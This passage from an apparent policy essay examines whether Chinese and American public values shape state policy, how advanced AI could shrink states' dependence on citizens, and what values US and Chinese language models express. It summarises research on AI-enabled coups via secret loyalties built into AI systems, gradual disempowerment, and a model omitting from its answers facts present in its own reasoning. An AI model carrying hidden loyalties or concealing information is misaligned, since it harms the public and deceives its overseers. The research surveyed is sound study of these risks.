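Even if the Chinese public has little say over national policy now, its values could matter in the long run by changing the political system. Welzel and Inglehart, who have made the best-known case for this, argue that as people become richer and more secure, they come to value free choice for its own sake and become willing to take risks together for it. Repression then becomes harder for rulers to sustain. Where people care less about free choice, rulers can withhold freedom with little resistance, or take it back after a revolution that only a small part of the public wanted. If they are right, a country should over time end up with about as much freedom as its people demand.

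Countries whose publics hold more emancipative values are much more democratic. But they are also richer and better educated, and many have been democracies for generations, so it's hard to know what caused what. *Democracy by Demand?* (Dahlum and Knutsen 2017) compared each country with itself over time, because countries such as Sweden and Egypt differ in many ways besides their values. It also adjusted for the unrepresentative set of countries in early surveys. After these adjustments, it found no robust evidence that self-expression values, which overlap heavily with emancipative values, make countries more democratic. The correlation could instead arise because living under democracy makes people value free choice.

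Welzel, Inglehart and Kruse (2017) replied in *Pitfalls in the Study of Democratization* that this kind of test is bound to miss the effect. Values shift slowly, while a regime may stay the same for forty years and then collapse in a month. In most years pressure builds without visible change, so researchers who look for a steady response will find none. They think researchers should compare regimes before and after periods of upheaval, and check whether countries moved towards the level of freedom that their people's values implied. Dahlum and Knutsen weren't persuaded and published a rejoinder.

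Welzel and his co-authors are right that slow causes and sudden effects are hard to detect with annual data. But their theory is also hard to refute, because it allows the effect to arrive at any time in the next few decades. Welzel's predictions for 2013 to 2020 turned out badly. Even if the theory is true, it gives little help in judging what a state will do with AI over the next ten or twenty years.

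Support for democracy itself might matter more than broad values. In *Does Public Support Help Democracy Survive?*, Claassen (2020) combined many surveys to estimate support for democracy in 135 countries over up to 29 years. He found that countries with higher support were more likely to remain democratic or become more so. Support seemed to do more to help existing democracies survive than to help new ones emerge.

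His estimates of support came with a margin of error, often a wide one for countries with few surveys, but his main analysis used only the best estimate for each year. *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty* (Tai, Hu and Solt 2022) repeated the analysis with the margins included, and the relationship between support and democracy was no longer statistically significant. Adding more survey data didn't change that. Support may still matter, since we can't tell whether democracy followed support in a country if we don't know whether support rose or fell. But the best recent evidence for the widely held belief that public support helps democracy survive is much weaker than it first appeared, and too weak to justify counting on the American public's attachment to democracy to protect American institutions.

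### Taiwan and mainland China

Taiwan is the obvious comparison for separating the influence of Chinese culture from that of Chinese government. Most of its people share a written language, family traditions and a Confucian heritage with the mainland. The Kuomintang, the party that lost the Chinese civil war, ruled the island under martial law until 1987. Taiwan held its first direct presidential election in 1996, and in 2000 the Kuomintang lost the presidency and gave it up peacefully.

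This disproves the strongest version of the cultural argument, that people with this heritage can't sustain a liberal democracy. It also weakens any forecast that treats the present Chinese state as the natural expression of Chinese values.

The comparison is much less useful for showing how regimes and values affect each other. In wave 7 of the World Values Survey, about 31 percent of Taiwanese respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with about 64 percent on the mainland. This could mean that democracy teaches people to be suspicious, that one-party rule produces harmony, or only that respondents on the mainland were thinking of a narrower set of people. We can't determine which explanation is right from a gap between two places with different governments.

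Taiwan and mainland China differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of values. Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945. The island became rich decades before the mainland did, never went through the Cultural Revolution, and depended on American protection, which gave its leaders a reason to please Washington by liberalising. It has about 23 million people, fewer than many Chinese provinces. The World Values Survey first covered Taiwan in the mid-1990s, when democratisation was well under way, so it has no record of what the Taiwanese valued beforehand. They may already have valued freedom more than people on the mainland did, which may have helped to bring democracy, or they may have come to value it afterwards, perhaps because of democracy.

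Taiwan also shows that a democracy can overrule its public on a question of values. In 2017 its constitutional court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry. In a referendum the next year, about 72 percent of voters voted to restrict marriage under the Civil Code to a man and a woman. The legislature left that part of the code alone but passed a separate law in 2019 that let same-sex couples marry. Many people consider this a triumph of liberal democracy, though it required overruling the majority.

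### AI policy as a current test

Americans' wishes for AI leadership and for safety rules may conflict. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, found that 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22 percent considered it not too important or not important at all. Americans agree more about rules. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

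The U.S. federal government put leadership in AI first. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI safety, and in July his administration published a plan for winning the AI race. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Meanwhile, California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans.

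So in 2025 the Senate's vote and California's law matched what most Americans said they wanted, and the president's orders mostly did not. His priorities were closer to those of his own voters. In Pew Research Center's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. People differed even more by age, with 56 percent of those 65 and over giving this answer, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. If policy follows whichever party holds power, a national average is a poor guide to what the United States will do with AI in any given year.

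Existing policy also has an advantage over proposed changes. In Gilens and Page's data, American majorities usually got their way when they opposed a change, but usually not when they favored one. Companies can train more powerful models without a new law, while a public that wants to restrain them usually needs one. The same public could therefore look influential on one AI question and powerless on another. It is also too early to judge whether governments will act on what their publics wanted in 2025, because Gilens and Page allowed four years for a policy to be adopted, which would run until 2029.

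The Chinese government's policy appears to match its public's views better. In Edelman's 2025 survey, 72 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a plan to spread AI through the whole economy, and from September regulators required online services to label AI-generated content. The students at Tsinghua and Peking University were optimistic about AI but wanted the state to control it, and a public that shares their views would have little reason to object to either policy.

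But Chinese state media promote AI heavily, so the government may have produced some of the enthusiasm that its policy now satisfies. We would learn more if Chinese opinion turned against something the leadership wanted, for example if AI put millions of graduates out of work while Beijing still wanted companies to adopt it quickly. If the government slowed adoption after complaints but before large protests, that would suggest it takes account of opinion on national aims. If it only improved unemployment benefits and removed the angry posts, it would be responding to the public much as the counties responded to the letter writers in Chen and colleagues' study.

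## How advanced AI could change a state's dependence on its people

Chinese county officials replied to more letters when the writers threatened trouble, because the officials stood to lose from it. Every government needs things that its people could refuse to provide. It needs workers and the taxes they pay, soldiers and police who carry out orders, and officials who keep records and pass on instructions. It also needs most people to obey the law most of the time, since no police force can watch everyone.

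Such refusals can decide who governs. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize control in Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. With armed drones that obeyed whoever gave the orders, the plotters wouldn't have needed those troops.

Advanced AI could reduce the public's leverage step by step:

1. AI systems and robots do most work more cheaply than people can. Wages become a smaller part of the country's income, and more of it goes to the owners of AI.
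2. The government gets most of its revenue by taxing those owners, or by owning the AI itself. Schools and hospitals no longer pay for themselves through the taxes of the people who use them.
3. AI does much of the work of soldiers, police and officials, so the state employs fewer people who might refuse an order or leak a document.
4. Strikes and protests cost the government less, and it can detect and stop them more cheaply.
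5. Leaders who disagree with the public can ignore it more often.

No state has yet used AI to become much less dependent on its people. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes still bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue, and every large army relies on human soldiers.

AI could also replace people in some roles before others. If it replaced most office workers but few soldiers, the government would still have to care what soldiers and their families thought. As long as the state needs people in one of these roles, somebody has leverage, but it may be a small group. Five thousand technicians who keep a country's data centres running could bargain hard with its rulers, but they might not ask for what the public wants. Being needed doesn't guarantee leverage, either. Foreign labourers do most of the work in Qatar, but the government can deport any who strike.

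### The selectorate model

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives a way to calculate how much a leader has to do for the public. In its model, the *selectorate* is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is enough voters to win an election. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of lecture slides on the model, gives party members as the selectorate in an autocracy and the central committee as the winning coalition. In China in 2012, that would have meant a selectorate of about 80 million and a winning coalition of about 200, or one in every 400,000 party members.

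The leader divides a budget between public goods that benefit everyone, such as the rule of law, and private goods for her supporters, such as jobs and contracts. She keeps the rest. A challenger makes a rival offer, and she loses office if too many of her supporters prefer it.

Suppose a country has 1,000 people, of whom 500 belong to the selectorate, and a budget of 1,000 units. Clean water for everyone costs 100 units and is worth 1 unit to each person. In the lecture slides' version of the model, the contest goes like this:

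1. The challenger promises to spend the whole budget, 100 on clean water and 900 on favours for his own coalition. Nobody knows who will end up in that coalition, so each member of the selectorate expects 900/500 = 1.8 units of favours on average, plus 1 from the water.
2. The leader's supporters already have a place in her coalition. She keeps them by giving each of them just over 2.8 units.
3. If she needs 251 supporters, clean water is a bargain, because it gives them for 100 units what would cost 251 in favours. She supplies the water, adds 1.8 units of favours per supporter, and spends about 552.
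4. If she needs only 20 supporters, one more unit of favours for each of them costs 20, so clean water isn't worth 100 to her. She spends 56 on favours, and everyone else gets nothing.

| Supporters needed | Cost of clean water | Does the leader supply it? | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 100 | Yes | 448 |
| 20 | 100 | No | 944 |
| 20 | 10 | Yes | 950 |
| 5 | 10 | No | 985 |

In this example, the leader supplies clean water whenever its cost is lower than the number of supporters she needs. AI could reduce that number by replacing soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate would matter. But it could also make public goods much cheaper, as in the third row. If the cost of water falls as fast as the number of supporters she needs, she still supplies it. If the number of supporters falls faster, the public may go without clean water even though it would take only 1 percent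 of the budget.

In the last three rows, the leader has more than 90 percent of the budget left. She could easily pay for the water out of that if she cared about her people, but the model assumes that she only wants office and money. It also treats the budget as fixed. In reality, a ruler whose workers fall ill soon has less to spend, which gives even a dictator a reason to supply clean water. An economy that ran on AI would remove that reason and make the assumption of a fixed budget more realistic.

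Critics who tested the theory on real governments found that the sizes of the two groups often don't predict what leaders do, or predict the opposite of what the theory implies. The theory helps explain why a small coalition could be bad for everyone outside it, but it's too unreliable to forecast what a particular government will do.

### The comparison with oil-rich states

Some governments already depend little on their people for money. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy pointed out that a state funded by oil income, such as Iran, could expand without taxing its citizens, and so had more freedom to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later scholars condensed this idea into the phrase "no representation without taxation", as Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*.

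Political scientists disagree about whether oil keeps dictators in power. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that earlier studies had mistaken other lasting differences between countries for the effect of oil. Using data going back to 1800, they followed individual countries over time and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic.

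In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the producers' rate, or five times their rate if only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person count as producers.

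Andersen and Ross also object to judging oil states by their own past, because that comparison can make oil look good for democracy. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other states democratized much faster.

The estimated effect depends heavily on the assumed starting date. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person is associated with a fall of about 1 point over five years on a 100-point scale of democracy if the effect began in 1980, and 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because the models combine autocracies and democracies, while other studies suggest that oil stops autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on democracies.

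Smith and Waldner are much more sceptical, arguing that any curse is found overwhelmingly in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Two large producers elsewhere, Indonesia and Mexico, became democracies around 2000. Ross (2013) nevertheless says in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that robust evidence shows petroleum prolongs authoritarian rule. *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, a meta-analysis, found a negative association between oil and democracy that varies notably by region and institutions. Oil money probably helps some autocracies survive where the state collects it, but there's little sign that it destroys established democracies.

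If AI works the same way, its effect depends on who collects the income. American AI companies are private, so the U.S. government can't fund itself from their income without taxing them much more heavily or taking them over. The Chinese state has more control over its companies and could probably get the income sooner. If the effect is limited to autocracies, AI would mostly reduce the influence of the Chinese public, which already has little say over national policy, while the American public would keep most of its influence.

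Oil is a poor model for AI in one respect, because oil income can replace taxes but not workers or soldiers. Iran's oil income didn't save the Shah in 1979, because striking oil workers had cut off much of it and the army finally declared itself neutral. If AI could have run the oil fields and policed the streets, he might have stayed in power. AI could therefore have a much larger effect on politics than oil has had, including in democracies.

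### Whose values would count instead

Several works from 2025 describe ways AI could reduce people's influence, and the value of knowing what a public thinks depends on which of them is right.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the comparison with oil to AI. It argues that states and companies which earn most of their income from AI will have little reason to invest in people, because people will no longer produce the returns. The public's values would gradually matter less, and those of the people who own or tax the AI would matter more. These people could still be a fairly large group of officials, executives and investors, so surveys of elites would become more useful and surveys of the public less so. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers a similar outcome, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho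 calls this a tail risk and thinks AI might also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

Even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants, but *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that advanced AI could let a few people seize power without them. Leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into widely used systems, or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that outperforms top human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking. The paper considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects the most likely plotters, and argues that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. If this is right, we would learn less about how the United States and China would use AI from either public's average universalism than from the safeguards that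 stop one person in each country from taking control of its AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a future in which even the powerful lose control, which requires neither a coup nor a single leap in AI capabilities. Companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI because those that don't will fall behind, and humans gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. A president or chief executive who wanted to spend more on foreigners or future generations might lose ground to competitors with every attempt. In that case, we could predict little about a state's behaviour from the values of its public or its elites, and competition might push China and the United States towards similar policies.

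*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, and points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to question. If AI puts millions of people out of work several years before it can replace soldiers and police, those people will still be able to vote and cause trouble, and they may well do so to slow AI down. But if surveillance and military AI come first, the public may lose its leverage before it loses its jobs. The order in which AI replaces different kinds of workers could therefore matter as much as the overall speed.

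### Facial recognition and protest in China

These arguments are mostly about systems that don't exist yet. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence on a technology already in use. It examines whether facial recognition helps Chinese local governments prevent unrest, and whether the government's demand for it helps the companies that make it.

The researchers collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news sources had reported in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases by the police and other security agencies from facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the province.

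Security agencies bought noticeably more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest. Places that expect trouble buy more of it, so comparing places that have a lot with places that have little wouldn't show whether it reduces unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which influences whether people protest but isn't influenced by police purchases. When the weather favoured unrest, less unrest occurred in areas whose security agencies already had more facial recognition. Facial recognition owned by hospitals, schools and public banks made no such difference, so the result probably isn't a side effect of an area being richer or more technologically advanced.

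Agencies that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a modest but concrete example of AI reducing the number of people a state needs to keep order.

The companies benefited too. Two years after its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products (a 49 percent increase), including products for ordinary commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. The demand for repression seems to have encouraged innovation in this industry, although people sometimes hope that repression will weaken autocracies in the long run by holding innovation back.

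The measure of unrest relies on news reports, so if police with better surveillance also discourage reporting, it could miss protests that still happen. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that their counts are very similar to those from other sources such as Radio Free Asia. This makes the problem less worrying but doesn't rule it out. They also don't claim that AI has so far been the main reason for China's political stability.

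Their data end before language models made it practical to analyse huge numbers of private messages. The National Endowment for Democracy (2025), an American foundation funded by Congress, describes newer Chinese surveillance systems called "city brains", but its description isn't evidence of how much dissent they prevent. A more informative study would send county governments letters like Chen and colleagues' and compare the replies from places with different amounts of surveillance. If officials answer letters because they fear protests, the threat of a protest should have less effect on those who can easily prevent one.

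### How AI could help the public

AI could also make it easier for people to watch their governments. Beraja and colleagues could study police purchases because the Chinese finance ministry keeps a database of contracts, and this kind of research now takes much less work with AI. Journalists and citizens could use it to check budgets, trace donations and compare what politicians promise with how they vote. A government could also invite millions of people to describe their concerns in their own words and use AI to summarise the answers, which would show it far more than a short opinion poll can.

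Better information helps most where people can act on it. American voters who discover that a senator has misled them can vote against him. But in the selectorate model, a leader who needs 200 supporters still needs only 200 after learning what the other 80 million party members want. She might use the information to make the smallest concessions that will prevent a protest. AI may also make complaints less effective, because officials who know that anyone can produce a thousand letters in a minute have less reason to take a letter as a sign of serious anger.

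Constitutions and elections may survive. An American president's party would still need to win votes however much of the country's income came from AI, and the evidence on oil suggests that established democracies can cope with income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work. But courts can't enforce their own rulings, and a president obeys them partly because officials, soldiers and police might refuse to help him defy them. If AI systems did those people's jobs, the constitution would be only as secure as the controls on those systems. Elections are therefore a good reason to expect the American public to keep much of its influence over the next few years, but a weaker reason if the state can one day run almost without people. They offer no such protection in China, where the public doesn't elect the national leadership.

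Some people also hope that secure rulers will repress less, because a government that fears an uprising may jail its critics, while one that knows it's safe can tolerate them. The Chinese purchases of facial recognition after unrest fit the first half of this argument, but the second half has less support. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, found that the longer a leader stays in power, the more public goods and freedoms decline, and the larger the share of benefits that consists of private rewards such as opportunities for corruption. These effects were smaller than those of coalition size, and the test is indirect because a long-serving leader isn't necessarily secure. Better surveillance might well reduce beatings and mass arrests, because the police could stop organisers before a crowd gathered, but people who can't organise also can't make the government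 change its policy.

### Pressure and upbringing

Public values can reach policy through pressure, when leaders fear losing votes, money or control. They can also reach it through upbringing, when leaders want much the same things as the public because they grew up in the same society. A simple way to combine the two is to let *P* be the public's average position on some question, *E* the leaders' position, and *w* the weight that pressure gives to the public, from 0 to 1:

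policy = *w* × *P* + (1 − *w*) × *E*

Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100, the public would give the interests of foreigners a weight of 60, and its leaders would give them 40. If *w*, the public's share of influence over policy, is 0.7, policy ends up at 54. If AI reduces *w* to 0.1, policy falls to 42, although nobody's values have changed. If leaders were more generous than the public, the same drop in *w* would help foreigners. If leaders and the public agreed completely, changing *w* would have no effect on policy.

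AI threatens public pressure on leaders more directly than it threatens the values they grew up with, because pressure depends on the government needing people, and AI could replace those people. The people likely to run China and the United States in the 2030s are already adults, and they formed most of their values long before chatbots were widely used. Even a leader who no longer needed the public would probably still share many of its values.

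The Gulf monarchies give some idea of what this could look like. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, rulers with plenty of oil money provide generously for citizens, who are a small minority, and far less for foreign workers. They may do so out of a sense of duty to their own people, in which case who benefits depends on the boundaries of the rulers' moral circle. But they may also be buying the loyalty of the only people who could easily remove them, so the example can't show that upbringing alone would protect anyone.

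Relying on upbringing also has drawbacks. A small group may differ from its society by chance or because of how its members rose to power, and a single ruler may differ even more. Upbringing also leaves leaders with the values of an earlier generation, whereas pressure can force them to follow when the public changes its mind. If the same few people stayed in power for decades, their values could end up very far from the public's. Their children might grow up with little contact with anyone outside the ruling group, and their closest advisers might be AI systems whose values came from a company's training choices.

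## Whose values American and Chinese AI systems express

Rulers who depended on few people would still need advisers and officials to carry out their orders, and AI systems could fill both roles. An AI adviser might influence which options a president considers. Systems that replace officials would also make thousands of small decisions that no leader reviews, such as which visa applications look suspicious. The values of these systems could therefore affect how a state acts, separately from the values of its public and its rulers.

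To include this route in the formula for policy, let *M* be the position that a state's AI systems favour and *a* their share of influence:

policy = (1 − *a*) × (*w* × *P* + (1 − *w*) × *E*) + *a* × *M*

Suppose that without AI systems, one country would give the interests of foreigners a weight of 42 and another would give them 62. If the AI systems in both countries favour a weight of 70 and have half the influence over policy, the weights become 56 and 66, and the gap shrinks from 20 to 10. If each country's systems instead had the values of its own public, they would restore some of the influence that public had lost.

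The best direct test suggests that Chinese AI models have mostly American values, at least on everyday moral questions. Many people assume instead that each country's AI has that country's values. For example, *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* (Shen and Kessler, 2024), written for the American think tank Third Way, describes national values as embedded in both countries' AI policies and technology.

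### Twenty models and two questionnaires

Haslett and colleagues gave ten American and ten Chinese language models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 and the 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce are justifiable. The models could answer only with a number. The researchers tested each model in English and in Chinese, and in each language the model was told it was American, told it was Chinese, or given no nationality. They repeated every combination 20 times, averaged the answers, and compared them with the answers of 1,032 people to the questionnaire and 5,165 people to the survey questions.

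An invented example with three statements shows how they measured similarity.

| | Care | Loyalty | Authority | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2, 0, −2 |
| American respondent | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2, −1, −1 |
| Chinese respondent | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0, 1, −1 |

1. Subtract each respondent's average rating from their ratings, as in the last column. (Haslett and colleagues also divide by the spread of each respondent's ratings, which doesn't change the result.)
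2. Multiply the model's three numbers by the respondent's and add up the products. This gives 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 for the American and 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 for the Chinese respondent.
3. Divide by the lengths of the two lists of numbers, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squares. The similarity is 6 / (√8 × √6) = 0.87 for the American and 2 / (√8 × √2) = 0.50 for the Chinese respondent.

The result is called the *cosine similarity*, and it runs from −1 to 1. Without the first step, the two figures would be 0.97 and 0.91, and most of the difference between them would disappear. But the first step also hides how strongly each respondent cares overall.

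All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their average similarity to American respondents was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents. This gap was only 0.03 larger for American models (about 0.315) than for Chinese models (about 0.285). On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2, the gap was about 0.18, with no detectable difference between American and Chinese models.

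Language and persona had small effects too. On the World Values Survey questions, a model was about 0.04 more similar to a public when it answered in that public's language, and about the same amount more similar when its persona had that public's nationality. On the other questionnaire, both effects were below 0.02. These figures slightly understate the change, because switching to Chinese moves a model both towards Chinese respondents and away from American ones. In a rough calculation that counts both movements, a typical model would be 0.38 closer to Americans than to Chinese respondents when answering in English as an American, and still 0.22 closer to Americans when answering in Chinese as a Chinese citizen.

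On the first questionnaire, the tilt came from statements about care, which Americans and the models rated much higher than Chinese respondents did. On the second, it came mainly from four questions. The models' answers, like Americans', were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents' answers, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits one isn't entitled to.

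The result for the World Values Survey questions is incomplete because the main comparison excludes five of the 20 models, which refused to answer some questions, such as the one on abortion. The 19 questions also leave out most of what matters for the long run. A model's answers could match Americans' views on divorce but differ from their views on free speech, foreigners or future generations.

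Developers publish little about how they train their models, so Haslett and colleagues could only suggest causes. About half of the text on the internet is in English. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models. Developers everywhere also train models to be harmless, which could push the models towards the high ratings for care that Americans give. If English text and the output of American models are the main cause, Chinese models could become less American as Chinese companies rely more on their own data.

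### Other questionnaires

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, reached a similar conclusion with a questionnaire, based on Hofstede's work, that gives each country six scores. They added up the differences between a model's scores and a country's, and called a total of 90 or less a strong alignment. In English, DeepSeek-V3.1 was 76 points from the United States and GPT-5 was 77. Two DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in every combination of language and persona.

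Some American models behaved differently. GPT-4.1 was strongly aligned with China when it answered in Chinese, and GPT-4 was closer to China than to the United States even in English, though not close to either. To get the models to respond, Luther and Brown asked about the feelings of "the average person", so the answers may reflect a model's beliefs about people more than its own values.

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite, that models reflect the country that made them. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debating website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". But their main comparison between the countries used only the statements on which the two pairs of models disagreed. This selection would make two groups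 look like opposites even if they agreed on 90 statements out of 100.

Their results for all the statements are more mixed. On a scale from −2 to 2 for acceptance of unequal power, DeepSeek-R1 scored −0.43 in Chinese, between the scores of the two American models in English (−0.10 for GPT-4.1 and −0.52 for Llama 3). Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.04. Negru and colleagues think Qwen fits Chinese culture well, but on this scale it scored much closer to GPT-4.1 than Llama 3 did.

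### How models describe political figures

People rarely ask a chatbot to rate divorce from 1 to 10. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) used a more natural request. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures in up to six languages, without saying they wanted an evaluation. In a new conversation, they then showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

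On this test, American models writing in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models writing in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable to Chinese, Soviet, Russian and North Korean leaders. The two groups differed in both language and developer's country, but Buyl and colleagues found that each made a difference when they examined it separately.

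Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with equality and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. Baidu's model favoured central planning, China and Russia more than Alibaba's did. So a state's choice of supplier could change the values of its AI systems even if it bought only from domestic companies.

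These findings are compatible with those of Haslett and colleagues, because a developer in China has strong reasons to control what its model writes about a dissident but fewer to control what it writes about casual sex.

### China's content rule

One of those reasons is legal. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The official list of these values includes democracy, patriotism, harmony, freedom and equality, so it gives little guidance on how to answer a moral questionnaire. The same article also contains more specific prohibitions, including bans on content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

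A company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training, and report the matter to the authorities. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia, counts 611 services that had registered by November 2025.

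Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 percent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. The five American models refused less than 3 percent of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were badly wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

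Pan and Xu also considered other explanations. If Chinese models refused mainly because they had learned from censored Chinese text, they should answer far more freely in English. They did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If they were simply less capable, they should also do badly on harmless topics, but the gap with American models shrank a lot on the 30 least sensitive questions. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals was also the only one released before the rule took effect. This suggests that the rule caused the refusals, but Pan and Xu point out that their study can't prove it.

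More recent tests have similar results. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers judged that 94 percent of Qwen's Chinese-language answers to sensitive questions used Communist Party propaganda framing, as did 78 percent of DeepSeek's. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), all six Chinese models failed a test on Taiwan's status, and two scored 0 out of 10 in both languages. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 well-founded claims critical of China to check whether models avoid the subject. Claude Opus 5, a recent American model, complied with 83 percent of requests involving these claims, compared with 70 percent for harmless claims. *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of two Chinese developers' low scores to political censorship.

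Counting refusals can miss much of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek blocked only 12 of 646 sensitive topics outright. More often, its final answer left out information that had appeared in its reasoning, especially about the government or calls to mobilise. An official relying on such a system for advice might never learn that people in his province were planning a protest, even though he would want to know.

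### State media in American models

The Chinese government also has some influence on American models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of training text and matched 1.64 percent of its Chinese-language documents to news that the state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

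To test whether scripted Chinese articles change a model's answers, researchers further trained Llama 2, an American model, on 6,400 of them. Its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were then more favourable than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Commercial American models were also more favourable to China's institutions when asked in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found the same pattern in the newest models available in 2026.

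### From answers to conduct

These studies all examined what models write, but a state would care more about what they do. Buyl and colleagues warn that models answer direct questions about values inconsistently, and that small changes in wording can alter the answers. An agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) also has instructions, deadlines and tools, so it might rate bribery as never justifiable and still arrange a suspicious payment when ordered to win a contract by Friday. A better test would put American and Chinese models in charge of the same simulated ministry and record which orders they refused and whose interests they neglected.

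The questionnaire results are also getting old, since the newest models they cover, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, came out in August 2025. The systems that matter most may not resemble public chatbots. The Chinese rule covers only services for the public in mainland China, so it doesn't govern a model that a ministry or research institute builds for its own use.

The biggest limitation is that a state can change a model. *Adversarial Alignment* (2026) describes a method for training a model to follow China's mainstream ideology on subjects such as sovereignty, religion and human rights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature inside DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 linked to agreement with the Chinese government. The researchers turned this feature up and down to test its effect. *Position* (2026) lists Vietnam, Russia and Iran among the other countries that have reportedly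 tried to develop models that fit their political agendas, and warns that companies could use the same techniques to promote their owners' views. In the United States, xAI has acknowledged that a change to Grok's software steered it towards a particular political topic.

Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that retraining can't easily remove the influence of particular training text without making the model worse. A government might therefore control what a model writes about Taiwan but fail to change its broader moral outlook, which is roughly the pattern in Chinese models today. Nobody has shown whether a determined state could change that outlook too, but if China's leaders came to see their models' American values as a problem, it would be risky to rely on those values lasting.

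If leaders can give their AI systems whatever values they like, *M* in the formula equals *E*, and the systems add to the leaders' influence. If *w* is 0.1 and AI systems hold half of the influence, the public's share would fall from 10 percent to 5 percent.

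## A worked estimate for the United States and China

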